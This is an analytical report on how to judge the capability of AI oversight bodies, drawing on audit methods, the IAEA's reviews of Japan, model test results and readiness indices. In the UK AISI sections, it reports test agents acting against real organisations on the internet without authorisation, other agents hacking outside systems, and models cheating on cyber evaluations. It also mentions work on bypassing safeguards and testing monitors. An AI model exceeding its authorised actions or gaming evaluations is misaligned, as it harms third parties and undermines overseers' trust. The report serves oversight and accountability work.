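American government auditors usually build a finding from a criterion, the actual situation, its cause and its effect, so anyone who disagrees can say which part is wrong. Here, GAO's criterion was NCUA's strategic plan, which called for policies that address new financial technology. NCUA's guidance covered only one type of model. NCUA officials said this was because credit unions had historically used interest rate models more than any other type. As a result, examiners and credit unions lacked clear expectations for the models that now help approve loans and detect fraud.

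GAO also found that NCUA has no legal power to examine the services that outside companies provide to credit unions, whereas the banking regulators can examine such services for banks. Credit unions typically buy AI from other companies because they can't afford to develop it themselves. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting NCUA the power to examine these suppliers' services, but Congress had not done so by February 2025.

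NCUA generally agreed that it should improve its guidance. Two months later, according to CU Times (2025), it concluded that guidance tailored to specific uses of AI would be more effective than the update GAO had recommended. In March 2026, NCUA told GAO that it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO judged that the page might help credit unions adopt AI but was not detailed guidance on managing models, so it left the recommendation open. In a survey, NCUA could have reported the web page as progress without anyone checking.

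Neither finding shows how many NCUA examiners could recognise a faulty AI model. GAO reported that, since fiscal 2020, the regulator of national banks had issued 17 formal demands for improvement related to AI, while NCUA had issued one similar document and a warning letter. NCUA's lower count could mean that its supervision is weaker or that credit unions use less AI than large banks do.

Part of the same report covers the regulators' own use of AI rather than their ability to oversee it. NCUA, for example, uses AI to flag unusual figures in credit unions' quarterly reports. The UK's National Audit Office reported on government departments' use of AI in March 2024, and GAO's earlier report on the Defense Department's AI workforce was also about government's own capabilities. Such audits are easy to mistake for audits of oversight because they cover technical skills in government.

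### Who could audit the three AI bodies

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and policies, published a special report on AI on 29 May 2024. It criticised weak coordination, poor monitoring of EU-funded projects and the lack of a quantified investment target, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. Heise's *EU Court of Auditors* adds that the EU had failed to speed up investment enough to catch up with the world's leading companies. These findings are mainly about building a European AI industry. The report came out two months before the AI Act entered into force, so it does not assess how well the AI Office enforces the Act.

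None of these audits examined the AI Office, UK AISI or CAISI as an overseer of frontier developers. The Court of Auditors could audit the AI Office, the National Audit Office could audit UK AISI, and GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general could audit CAISI. An assessor should check what these auditors have published before claiming that nobody has audited one of these bodies. In February 2026 Senator Todd Young introduced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and require reports and audits by GAO and an inspector general, according to Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation.

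Auditors need technical staff too. Without such staff, they can check whether an oversight body followed its procedures and spent its money properly, but not whether its tests of a model were any good. In its *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030*, the European Court of Auditors set a goal of strengthening its ability to audit projects and systems that use AI.

### Four international methods

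In several older industries, international bodies have established ways of reviewing national regulators. They all examine technical staff, but they report the results differently.

| Method | Form of the result | What it asks about technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), regulatory review missions | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices | Does the regulator's size suit the facilities it oversees, and can its staff check safety assessments? |
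| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), safety oversight audits | Percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer | Has the authority set minimum qualifications for its inspectors, and does it train them? |
| World Health Organization (WHO), Global Benchmarking Tool | Maturity level from 1 to 4 | Does the medicines regulator have enough competent staff for each of its functions? |
| Basel Core Principles for bank supervision | One of four grades for each principle | Do the supervisor's budget, pay and skills suit the banks it oversees? |

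The IAEA sends a team of senior regulators from other countries when a government asks for one. The team compares the country's regulator with the IAEA's safety standards. Its report lists each recommendation, suggestion or good practice with the paragraph of the standards it is based on. The report gives no overall score, and the IAEA warns readers not to compare countries by the number of findings.

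ICAO, the UN aviation agency, asks national authorities several hundred questions and marks each applicable answer as satisfactory or not. It scores eight elements, one of which is qualified technical staff. In an invented example, an authority that gave satisfactory answers to 45 of 60 applicable questions about staff would score 75% on that element. The method's weakness is that every question counts equally, so missing training records can lower the score as much as having no qualified inspectors for a type of work.

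WHO's tool handles serious gaps better because a medicines regulator can't make up for a shortage of reviewers with good records. The tool sets requirements for each maturity level, and a regulator has to meet the basic ones before it can reach a higher level. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning regulatory system. For functions such as approving medicines, the assessors look for enough competent staff, up-to-date job descriptions, a training plan and records of the training.

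The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess bank supervisors against 29 Basel principles and grade each one as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The principle that covers staff and money also covers the supervisor's independence, accountability and legal protection. A supervisor with excellent staff but a finance minister who interferes in its work could therefore get the same grade as an independent one that can't afford enough examiners. Judging technical capacity from the grade requires reading the explanation beneath it.

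All four assess whether staffing is adequate for the work, and none sets a minimum number of technical staff. The result therefore depends heavily on how carefully the reviewers and the regulator have estimated that work.

### How reviewers judged Japan's nuclear staff

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) shows how a review team handles staffing. In June 2007, ten experts from nine countries and a few IAEA staff spent six days reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated Japan's nuclear plants. NISA had already assessed itself with an IAEA questionnaire, and a smaller team had visited in February to check its answers for gaps. The full team interviewed officials, read documents and watched an inspection.

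The criteria came from the IAEA's standards. A regulator had to be of a size "commensurate with the extent and nature of the facilities" it regulated. It also needed full-time staff who could either assess safety themselves or evaluate consultants' assessments.

The team reported that NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety. A support organisation that carried out some of the inspections had about 460, and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked licensing decisions, had about 110, for a total of about 920. The government planned to cut administrative posts by 5% over five years, equal to about 18 of NISA's 350. Staff also changed jobs every two to three years under a government rule, so between a third and a half of posts would turn over each year. NISA tried to limit the loss of knowledge by moving its technical experts only within the agency.

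The team praised NISA's recruitment and training as a good practice that let the agency "achieve and maintain high technical competence". It recommended a workforce plan that would identify the minimum staff needed for each task, and suggested different patterns of job rotation, particularly for senior managers.

The recommendation was sound, but it revealed a gap in the review, because without a workforce plan neither NISA nor the reviewers could show whether 920 people were enough to meet the standard. The evidence for the praise was also weaker than it seemed, because the team had examined how NISA recruited and trained people but had not tested what they could do. In the same chapter, the team even recommended that NISA teach its inspectors more about how plants operate.

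The result would have looked different under another method. An auditor using ICAO's questions would probably have given NISA good marks for its training programme and a bad mark for lacking a workforce plan, then combined them into a percentage. A Basel assessor might have graded NISA largely compliant.

### Whether good reviews predict good oversight

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The 2007 review had reported that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety and had thoroughly investigated major incidents. It also identified several of the weaknesses that later mattered, but did not treat the most important one as urgent.

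That weakness was in preparing for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand. The reviewers recorded that Japan had no legal rules on such accidents, because it considered its plants adequately safe already, and that operators took measures against them voluntarily. They suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, but did not include this among the five matters they said should have high priority, such as relations with industry and a better management system.

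Sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the sites on the team's programme, harder than the plant's design had assumed. The running reactors shut down safely, but the event showed that a Japanese plant could face conditions its designers had not expected. When the IAEA issued its report five months later, the matter was still only a suggestion.

The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident concluded that people in Japan had widely assumed that a nuclear accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable". NucNet, a nuclear news agency, quotes the report's finding that operators accepted this assumption and that neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The 2007 team had also recorded this assumption without challenging it.

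The review also overstated NISA's independence. NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers considered it "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. They had the impression that NISA overruled plant operators instead of listening to them. But in 2012, Japan's parliamentary inquiry reported that the industry had captured its regulators.

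*Lessons From Fukushima* compared four inquiries into the nuclear accident and found broad agreement that regulatory oversight was weak and preparation for risks was poor. This agreement is more convincing than a single inquiry, which could be biased, especially because the organisers of each inquiry had distrusted the others. The report by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, was the main exception on some points.

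Some of the review's criticisms were right but had no effect. *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) describes a January 2016 mission to the regulator that replaced NISA. In it, the Japanese regulator Masakazu Shima says the 2007 mission had already raised the problem with inspections but Japan never acted. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up mission two to four years after the first. Japan had not had one when the tsunami struck, three years and eight months after the review.

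The two missions also show why counting findings is misleading. The 2007 report listed at least 12 good practices, while the 2016 mission identified two, along with 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. The 2016 team reported that Japanese regulation had improved since the accident, although the counts suggest it had become much worse. The later reviewers may have been stricter or looked at more areas.

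Fukushima is one case, and hindsight makes its warning signs easier to see. Bank supervision allows a broader test because many countries have received Basel grades. In 2010 the economists Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared these grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured soundness by comparing each bank's capital and profits with how much its profits varied. They found no robust link between soundness and compliance, either overall or with particular groups of principles.

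That does not prove that the assessments are worthless. As with supervisors' working hours, weak banks may attract better supervision, which would hide some of its benefit. The grades may also measure laws and procedures better than they measure what supervisors do. But a good grade alone should not persuade anyone that a regulator is effective. A specific criticism is more useful, because an assessor can ask the regulator a year later what it has done in response.

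### What a review of an AI oversight body would examine

A review team could adapt the IAEA's approach to the AI Office, UK AISI or CAISI. The team would need several weeks and the right to choose which records it saw. The table lists five suggested subjects for the review.

| Subject | Evidence to examine | Reason for criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | The body's task list, working time and vacancies | Nobody can explain how managers decided how many testers they need |
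| Use of contractors | A contractor's test and the staff's notes on it | Staff accepted the result without checking the method |
| Changes to models | Messages about a model that changed after a test | The testers learned of the change from the news |
| Independence | Draft and final versions of a report on a developer | Officials softened a finding without a technical reason |
| Worst-case assumptions | The risks that the body has decided not to test for | The only reason is that the developer considers them unlikely |

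The last row is the main lesson from Japan. Reviewers should ask the body which accidents it considers too unlikely to prepare for, then ask someone who works for neither the body nor the developers to argue against that judgment. Reviewers should also rank their findings by the harm that could result. An untested assumption about a model escaping its developer's control would then rank above an out-of-date training manual, even if only the manual broke a written rule.

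Before starting, the team should also agree on a follow-up date. Four years would be too long for AI, because by then a body could have different staff and be testing very different models. A year would give the body time to fix most problems while the findings were still relevant.

The first obstacle is that no international standard defines what a competent AI oversight body should be able to do. The IAEA team, by contrast, could point to a paragraph that Japan had accepted as an IAEA member. NIST's framework doesn't fill the gap, because it covers organisations that build or use AI and includes little about the skills of the people who supervise them. Reviewers could start with the oversight body's legal mandate and publish their own criteria in advance, so that critics could dispute the criteria before they knew whether the body had passed.

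Another problem is that the public can't see much of the evidence, because a test report may describe how to get past a model's safeguards or contain a developer's trade secrets. Reviewers with security clearance could read the reports and publish only their conclusions. In a hypothetical review of ten tests, they might report that the records supported the stated conclusion in seven, that two lacked the logs needed to check it, and that one had tested the wrong version of the model. This would tell the public something about the quality of the work without helping an attacker. But the developers or the law would have to allow the reviewers access, which UK AISI and CAISI can't guarantee.

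The hardest part of an outside review may be finding independent reviewers. Suppose 60 people in the world are qualified to judge tests of autonomous agents (an invented figure). If 40 work for developers, another 10 own shares in a developer and 4 work for the body under review, only 6 remain. Some of those 6 may hope to work for a developer later, or belong to an evaluation company that wants a contract from the body. Staff from another country's institute would know the work well, but they might be lenient with a partner that could review them next year.

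A mixed team would need fewer AI specialists. People who have reviewed nuclear or aviation regulators know how to trace a decision through an agency's records, and two or three AI specialists could judge the tests. Developers' staff could give evidence about the body's work without voting on the findings. The team should publish each member's employers and shareholdings over the previous few years so that readers can judge its independence.

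## Judging capability by the work a regulator produces

Anyone can examine what a regulator publishes, but a review team needs permission to see its records. Test reports, requests to companies and fixes that developers make in response to a finding are better evidence of competence than headcount. To compare these outputs, an assessor has to decide what to count and what to divide it by.

### Six output indicators

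| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Major releases tested ÷ all major releases |
| Timeliness | Days from access to result, and days from release to result |
| Independent discovery | Number of faults found that the developer had not already reported |
| Reproducibility | Results that another team obtained again ÷ results that another team tried to obtain again |
| Use | Findings that changed a decision or a safeguard ÷ findings delivered |
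| Detection | Incidents found without the developer's help ÷ all known incidents |

To judge whether a regulator's results are timely, we need to know when it got access to the model and when the model was released, as well as when it reported the results. Suppose an institute gets access to a model on 1 March, reports its results to the developer on 12 March, and the developer releases the model on 15 March. The results took 11 days and came three days before release, so the developer could still act on them. If the developer had given access on 14 March, the same 11 days of work would have produced results ten days after release. They would have been much less useful, and the developer would have caused the delay by giving access late.

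The other formulas depend on information that the oversight body doesn't control. The number of major releases has to come from the developers' announcements, because coverage would always be 100% if the institute counted only the models it chose to test. Measuring independent discovery requires a list of the faults the developer knew about before the test.

### What UK AISI tested in 2026

UK AISI publishes far more than the other two bodies. Its blog carried 41 posts between 2 February and 26 October 2026, but only five present evaluations of models named in the title or summary. The rest include software tools, grants, a partnership with Microsoft and research that doesn't focus on a particular model. Counting posts would give the Microsoft partnership the same weight as a test of Anthropic's most capable model.

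The five published evaluations cover six models: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, and the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. If the industry made 20 major releases in that period (an assumed figure), the evaluations would cover 30% of them. Of the five leading American developers used for the staffing ratios, the evaluations include models from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google, Microsoft or xAI. The institute has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so it may have tested their models without publishing the results.

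All five evaluations concern cyberattacks. The institute also published work on biology and on whether models would sabotage safety research, but the blog's summaries didn't show which models went through which tests. A table of models against risks would show the gaps much better than a single coverage figure.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows what a useful published result contains. It reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged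 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute also states the test conditions, which limit what the result means. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still making progress at that limit. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment.

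GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10.

These results came quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the evaluation's place in the blog's dated list shows that it appeared by 20 April, at most 13 days later. The Astra result came on 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI launched the model that month. These dates don't show how long the tests took, because the summaries omit when the institute got access.

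A regulator's speed matters because the models improve so fast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities, measured by the length of task they could complete, were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and a report comes out three months late, the models it describes can complete tasks only about two-thirds as long as the best models can by then.

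### Whether another team would get the same result

An outsider can repeat a test only if the report gives the number of attempts, the computing budget and the model version. The Mythos Preview report gives the first two. The institute has separately shown that raising the computing budget changes measured capability, so a score means little without the budget. To repeat the company network test, an outsider would also need the simulated network or a close copy.

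Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The difference between three successes and six could easily be chance, though the newer version of Mythos Preview may well be better at this attack. If a team repeated the first test and got one success or five, its result would be consistent with the original.

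For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed the same company network attack in 1 of 10 attempts. That test alone isn't enough to say confidently that Kimi K3 is weaker than Mythos Preview. A second test in the same assessment showed a much clearer difference between the models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models fully exploited a software weakness in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none.

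Cheating can also distort a score. In July UK AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that solves a challenge by exploiting a mistake in the test shows some skill, but not the skill the testers meant to measure. Testers should therefore report how they looked for cheating and whether they removed the affected runs.

Outsiders can best check an oversight body's work when it covers models with public weights. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, and any capable university team could do the same. For Mythos Preview, outsiders have to rely more on comparing published claims. Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find on the model's cyber abilities in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Such a review can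 reveal disagreements between sources, but it can't replace repeating the tests.

### The July test runs on the live internet

UK AISI's most revealing output of 2026 came from a test that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July, agents that were supposed to be solving a fictional cybersecurity challenge acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out the most they can do.

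Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that an agent took action the institute had not authorised in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts don't show how likely each was to misbehave. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agents' attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

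The institute deserves some credit for its response. Its staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. It stopped the tests and, on 4 August, published an account. On 1 October it described changes to its test security and the work still to do, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

But the agents had been acting for up to three days before anyone noticed. The institute had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do on the internet, which Out-Law lists as one possible contributing factor. A simple count of outputs would treat the episode as a success, since it produced new knowledge about two models, a technical report and a follow-up study. The institute also failed to contain a test, however, and an assessor should record both the success and the failure. Giving credit only for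 the finding would reward a body for running tests less carefully.

### Faults that developers credit to the two institutes

According to the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their recent models (model cards) credit UK AISI with finding several faults and CAISI with finding none. Transformer doesn't say how many faults there were, how serious they were or whether the developers fixed them. Until somebody counts the entries in each model card, the claim rests on one outlet's reading of two developers' documents and can't support a numerical comparison.

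The part about UK AISI is plausible, because much of its published work is about finding such faults. In February it described an automated method for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended models, and in July it reported on tests of the monitoring systems that developers use internally.

Even if the cards list no findings from CAISI, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers write the cards and decide whom to credit. CAISI may have reported faults privately, or the developer may have found them first. In September 2025, OpenAI did credit CAISI with finding two previously unknown security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and said it had repaired them within one business day. Those findings would count under both independent discovery and use.

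Raw fault counts can also mislead, because a careful developer leaves fewer faults for anyone else to find. A better method is to have the developer and the institute search separately, then compare their lists. Suppose the developer finds 20 faults, the institute finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The institute found half of the developer's 20, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the two teams found 25, so about five remain.

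This calculation, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of how many remain too low. Still, the calculation gives the institute a detection rate of 50%, which is a better measure of its skill than its count of five new faults. If the developer improved its own testing and found 28 of the 30 faults, the institute might report only one new fault without having become any worse at finding them.

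Evidence that developers used the findings is harder to collect. An assessor should ask the developer for the date of each repair and ask the institute to test the repaired version. The count should include only findings that reached the developer early enough to act on, and separate repairs from decisions to delay a release or restrict who can use a model. A developer might reject a finding for a good reason, so the target isn't necessarily for developers to use 100% of findings.

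### CAISI before and after June 2026

CAISI's recent public assessments mostly concern Chinese models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Between the two, it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking in cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but that it was behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2. In late 2024, under its previous name, it worked with the British institute to release joint tests of two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

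In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. Budd (2026) refers to "reports" of the order, so his letter doesn't independently confirm it. He notes that a presidential order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

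The halt was either partial or temporary. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, judging by its place in UK AISI's dated list, and it also appeared on NIST's website. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to make its weights available for download by 27 July, so the assessment came out a week after the release and four days before the deadline for the weights. The assessment was timely, and it came when many people might have assumed that CAISI had stopped working.

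How much a body publishes depends on how much work it completes and what share of it is released. Suppose CAISI completes 12 assessments a year and publishes half of them (invented figures). Its published output would fall from six to zero if the White House forbade publication, but also if CAISI lost all its testers. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing models. The lack of publications after June therefore reflects limits on disclosure rather than a lack of ability, and an assessor should enter "not disclosed" in the table instead of zero.

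CAISI could help by publishing how many assessments it completes each quarter and what kinds of risk they cover, without the results. Disclosure should be measured separately, because withholding results does harm even when the tests are excellent. Other teams can't find mistakes in a method they haven't seen, and Budd argued that open findings help companies avoid unsafe models. Where a finding would help an attacker, delaying publication until the developer has fixed the fault would often be enough.

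### The EU AI Office's first requests for information

The EU AI Office publishes no model evaluations comparable to the two institutes', so its visible output consists mostly of requests to companies. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to enforce them. That date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, which began on Monday the 24th.

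In its safety requests, the office asked developers how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent another set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. By number of letters, most of the office's activity concerned copyright, though a single security request to a frontier developer could involve far more technical work.

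The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, so the share of providers that received requests cannot be calculated. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, told Euractiv in August that the requests did not go to every provider, because the office had already been in close contact with some. In November she told Portuguese journalists that it had written to all the main AI companies. Both statements could be true if the second referred only to the safety requests.

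The news coverage also makes it easy to count the same request twice. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a retelling of that report, quotes Virkkunen saying that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October news was probably about those requests, with two recipients now named.

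On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. By then all the companies had answered the first round and the office was analysing their replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

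These are good questions, because most of them require a number, a name or a date that the office can later check, but they came late. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents, so 98 days passed before the office sent its specific written questions. Some of the delay may have been sensible, since the officials were already talking to the companies informally, but outsiders can't tell whether it was.

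Neither Uuk's account of 24 November nor Mätzler's of 2 December mentions a model evaluation, a corrective order or a fine. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen has said that the first step is always a request for information. The office has so far shown that it can ask sensible questions and follow them up, but it is still unknown whether its staff can tell a true answer from a false one. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

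### Detecting incidents without the developer's help

A regulator that learns of incidents only from the company involved depends on that company's honesty and monitoring. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The officials were better placed to know what the Commission had heard, but in both accounts the information about the attack came from OpenAI.

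By November the Commission's account had become less reassuring. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents can't be enough, because a developer can't report incidents it hasn't noticed.

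An Australian case shows how long a government can be unaware of an incident in its own systems. An OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government reportedly learned of it from OpenAI in September, about 9 to 17 weeks later. The dates need confirming. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI models got into Australian and Canadian government systems in July. If that was the same event, the delay was about 5 to 13 weeks.

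Whichever date is used, Australia gets no credit for detection. But the case is weak evidence of any AI oversight body's skill, because none of them watches Medicare's network. Medicare's own security staff and OpenAI were best placed to notice the incident. An AI regulator could have learned of it earlier only by demanding OpenAI's records of its agents' activity or by receiving an alert from the security staff. Detection therefore mostly measures how well a country's agencies and companies work together. UK AISI did discover its July incident itself, but that incident happened on its own computers.

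A more awkward flaw in the detection rate is that nobody can count undiscovered incidents. Suppose ten incidents take place, and the government finds two while developers report the other eight, giving the government a detection rate of 20%. If the developers were less honest and reported only three, the government would appear to have found two of five, and its rate would double to 40% even though it was no better at finding incidents.

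Exercises avoid this problem because the organiser knows how many incidents there were. With the permission of several public agencies, a security team could stage 20 harmless intrusions by AI agents and record which ones the agencies noticed, and when. If they noticed six, their detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. Twenty intrusions are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show if a country's agencies miss almost all of them.

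### How output indicators mislead

Developers can change an oversight body's results by changing its access to models. If a body receives access to 8 of 20 major models and tests all 8, an assessor should report both that it tested 40% of major models and that it tested 100% of those it could access. The body may also avoid publishing embarrassing findings if it fears losing access to the next model. This would weaken its record of independent discovery, while a stricter body that had lost its access would have lower coverage.

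Counting the tests a regulator runs overstates its capability when many of them are easy. A team could run a hundred old question-and-answer tests in the time it takes to build one simulated network with active defenders, but it would learn almost nothing about a leading model from the old tests. UK AISI has said that simulations without defences will stop distinguishing between the most capable models. An assessor should therefore ask what decision each test could have changed. A test that every recent model passes, or that every one fails, can't help anyone decide between them.

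These figures don't include prevented harm, and good work can even lower them. If a developer improves its safeguards because it expects UK AISI to test them, the institute will find fewer faults. A body can also look busy because developers have become careless. Anyone using these figures needs to compare the faults each test finds with how hard they were to find, perhaps by giving the same model to an outside team for a week.

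A published target also gives the body a reason to change what it counts. If ministers asked for 90% coverage, the simplest response would be to test every model for one day. A target for the number of faults reported would encourage testers to report one weakness five times, once for each way of exploiting it. A target for the number of days between access and result would discourage long investigations such as UK AISI's study of its July incident, which took almost three months.

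Assessors can make the assessment harder to game by fixing the definitions in advance and having outsiders examine a random sample of the work. They could also keep part of the marking scheme secret, for instance by waiting until the year has ended to choose which five tests to examine in detail. The regulator would then have to do all of its tests properly. But secrecy would make it harder for the regulator to dispute an unfair mark, so the assessors should publish the scheme with their results.

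## What government AI readiness indices measure

UK AISI publishes detailed model tests and the EU AI Office publishes none, so their output is hard to compare. People who want a simple comparison between countries often use an AI readiness index, which scores and ranks each country. One of the best-known indices ranks the United States first and the United Kingdom third. Neither rank is good evidence that the country can oversee frontier developers, because the index was designed to measure something else.

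### How analysts build an index

A readiness index is a composite index, a single number that combines many measurements. To build one, analysts choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, weight them and combine them. GAO describes these steps in a May 2026 framework for comparing countries' strength in AI, and advises analysts to test how much each choice changes the result.

Several indices record whether a government has a national AI strategy, because an indicator needs data for nearly every country and this is easy to check from a distance. GAO points out that recording the existence of a strategy or counting AI laws doesn't show whether the strategy or the laws are effective.

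The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of indicator. Suppose three countries have 100, 40 and 20 people who can test AI models. One common method gives the highest country 100 points and the lowest 0, and places the others proportionally between them. The scores are then 100, 25 and 0, even though the last country has 20 testers. If a fourth country with 500 testers joins the index, the first country's score falls from 100 to 17 although its staff hasn't changed. Another method scores each country as a percentage of a fixed reference, capped at 100. If the reference is 50 testers, the original three countries score 100, 80 and 40.

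An index's weights reflect a judgement about what matters most. A panel of experts sets the weights for Stanford University's index, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives equal weight to the four parts of its AI Preparedness Index. Most indices then add up the weighted scores to produce an arithmetic mean.

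The OECD warns that users often misinterpret composite indices because they can't see how analysts produced the numbers. It still publishes some because a single number is easier to interpret than a trend across many indicators.

### The Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. In the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess how far governments can "harness AI to benefit the public", scoring 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars.

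The table shows the pillars, the parts of their definitions that come closest to oversight, and the scores of the three leading countries. The weights, inferred from the published scores, reproduce the totals of these countries and of Canada, Brazil and Chile to within rounding.

| Pillar | Weight | Closest to oversight | US | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | Resources for AI policy, international cooperation | 92.50 | 77.50 | 100.00 |
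| Governance | 15% | Principles for AI and support for regulatory compliance | 82.50 | 90.00 | 92.27 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Nothing | 91.77 | 76.27 | 72.49 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | Nothing | 92.87 | 97.18 | 68.93 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | Nothing, though it covers the supply of skilled people | 88.16 | 68.20 | 68.46 |
| Resilience | 10% | Monitoring of risks to national safety and security | 78.28 | 88.63 | 83.30 |
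| Total | 100% | | 88.36 | 80.81 | 77.75 |

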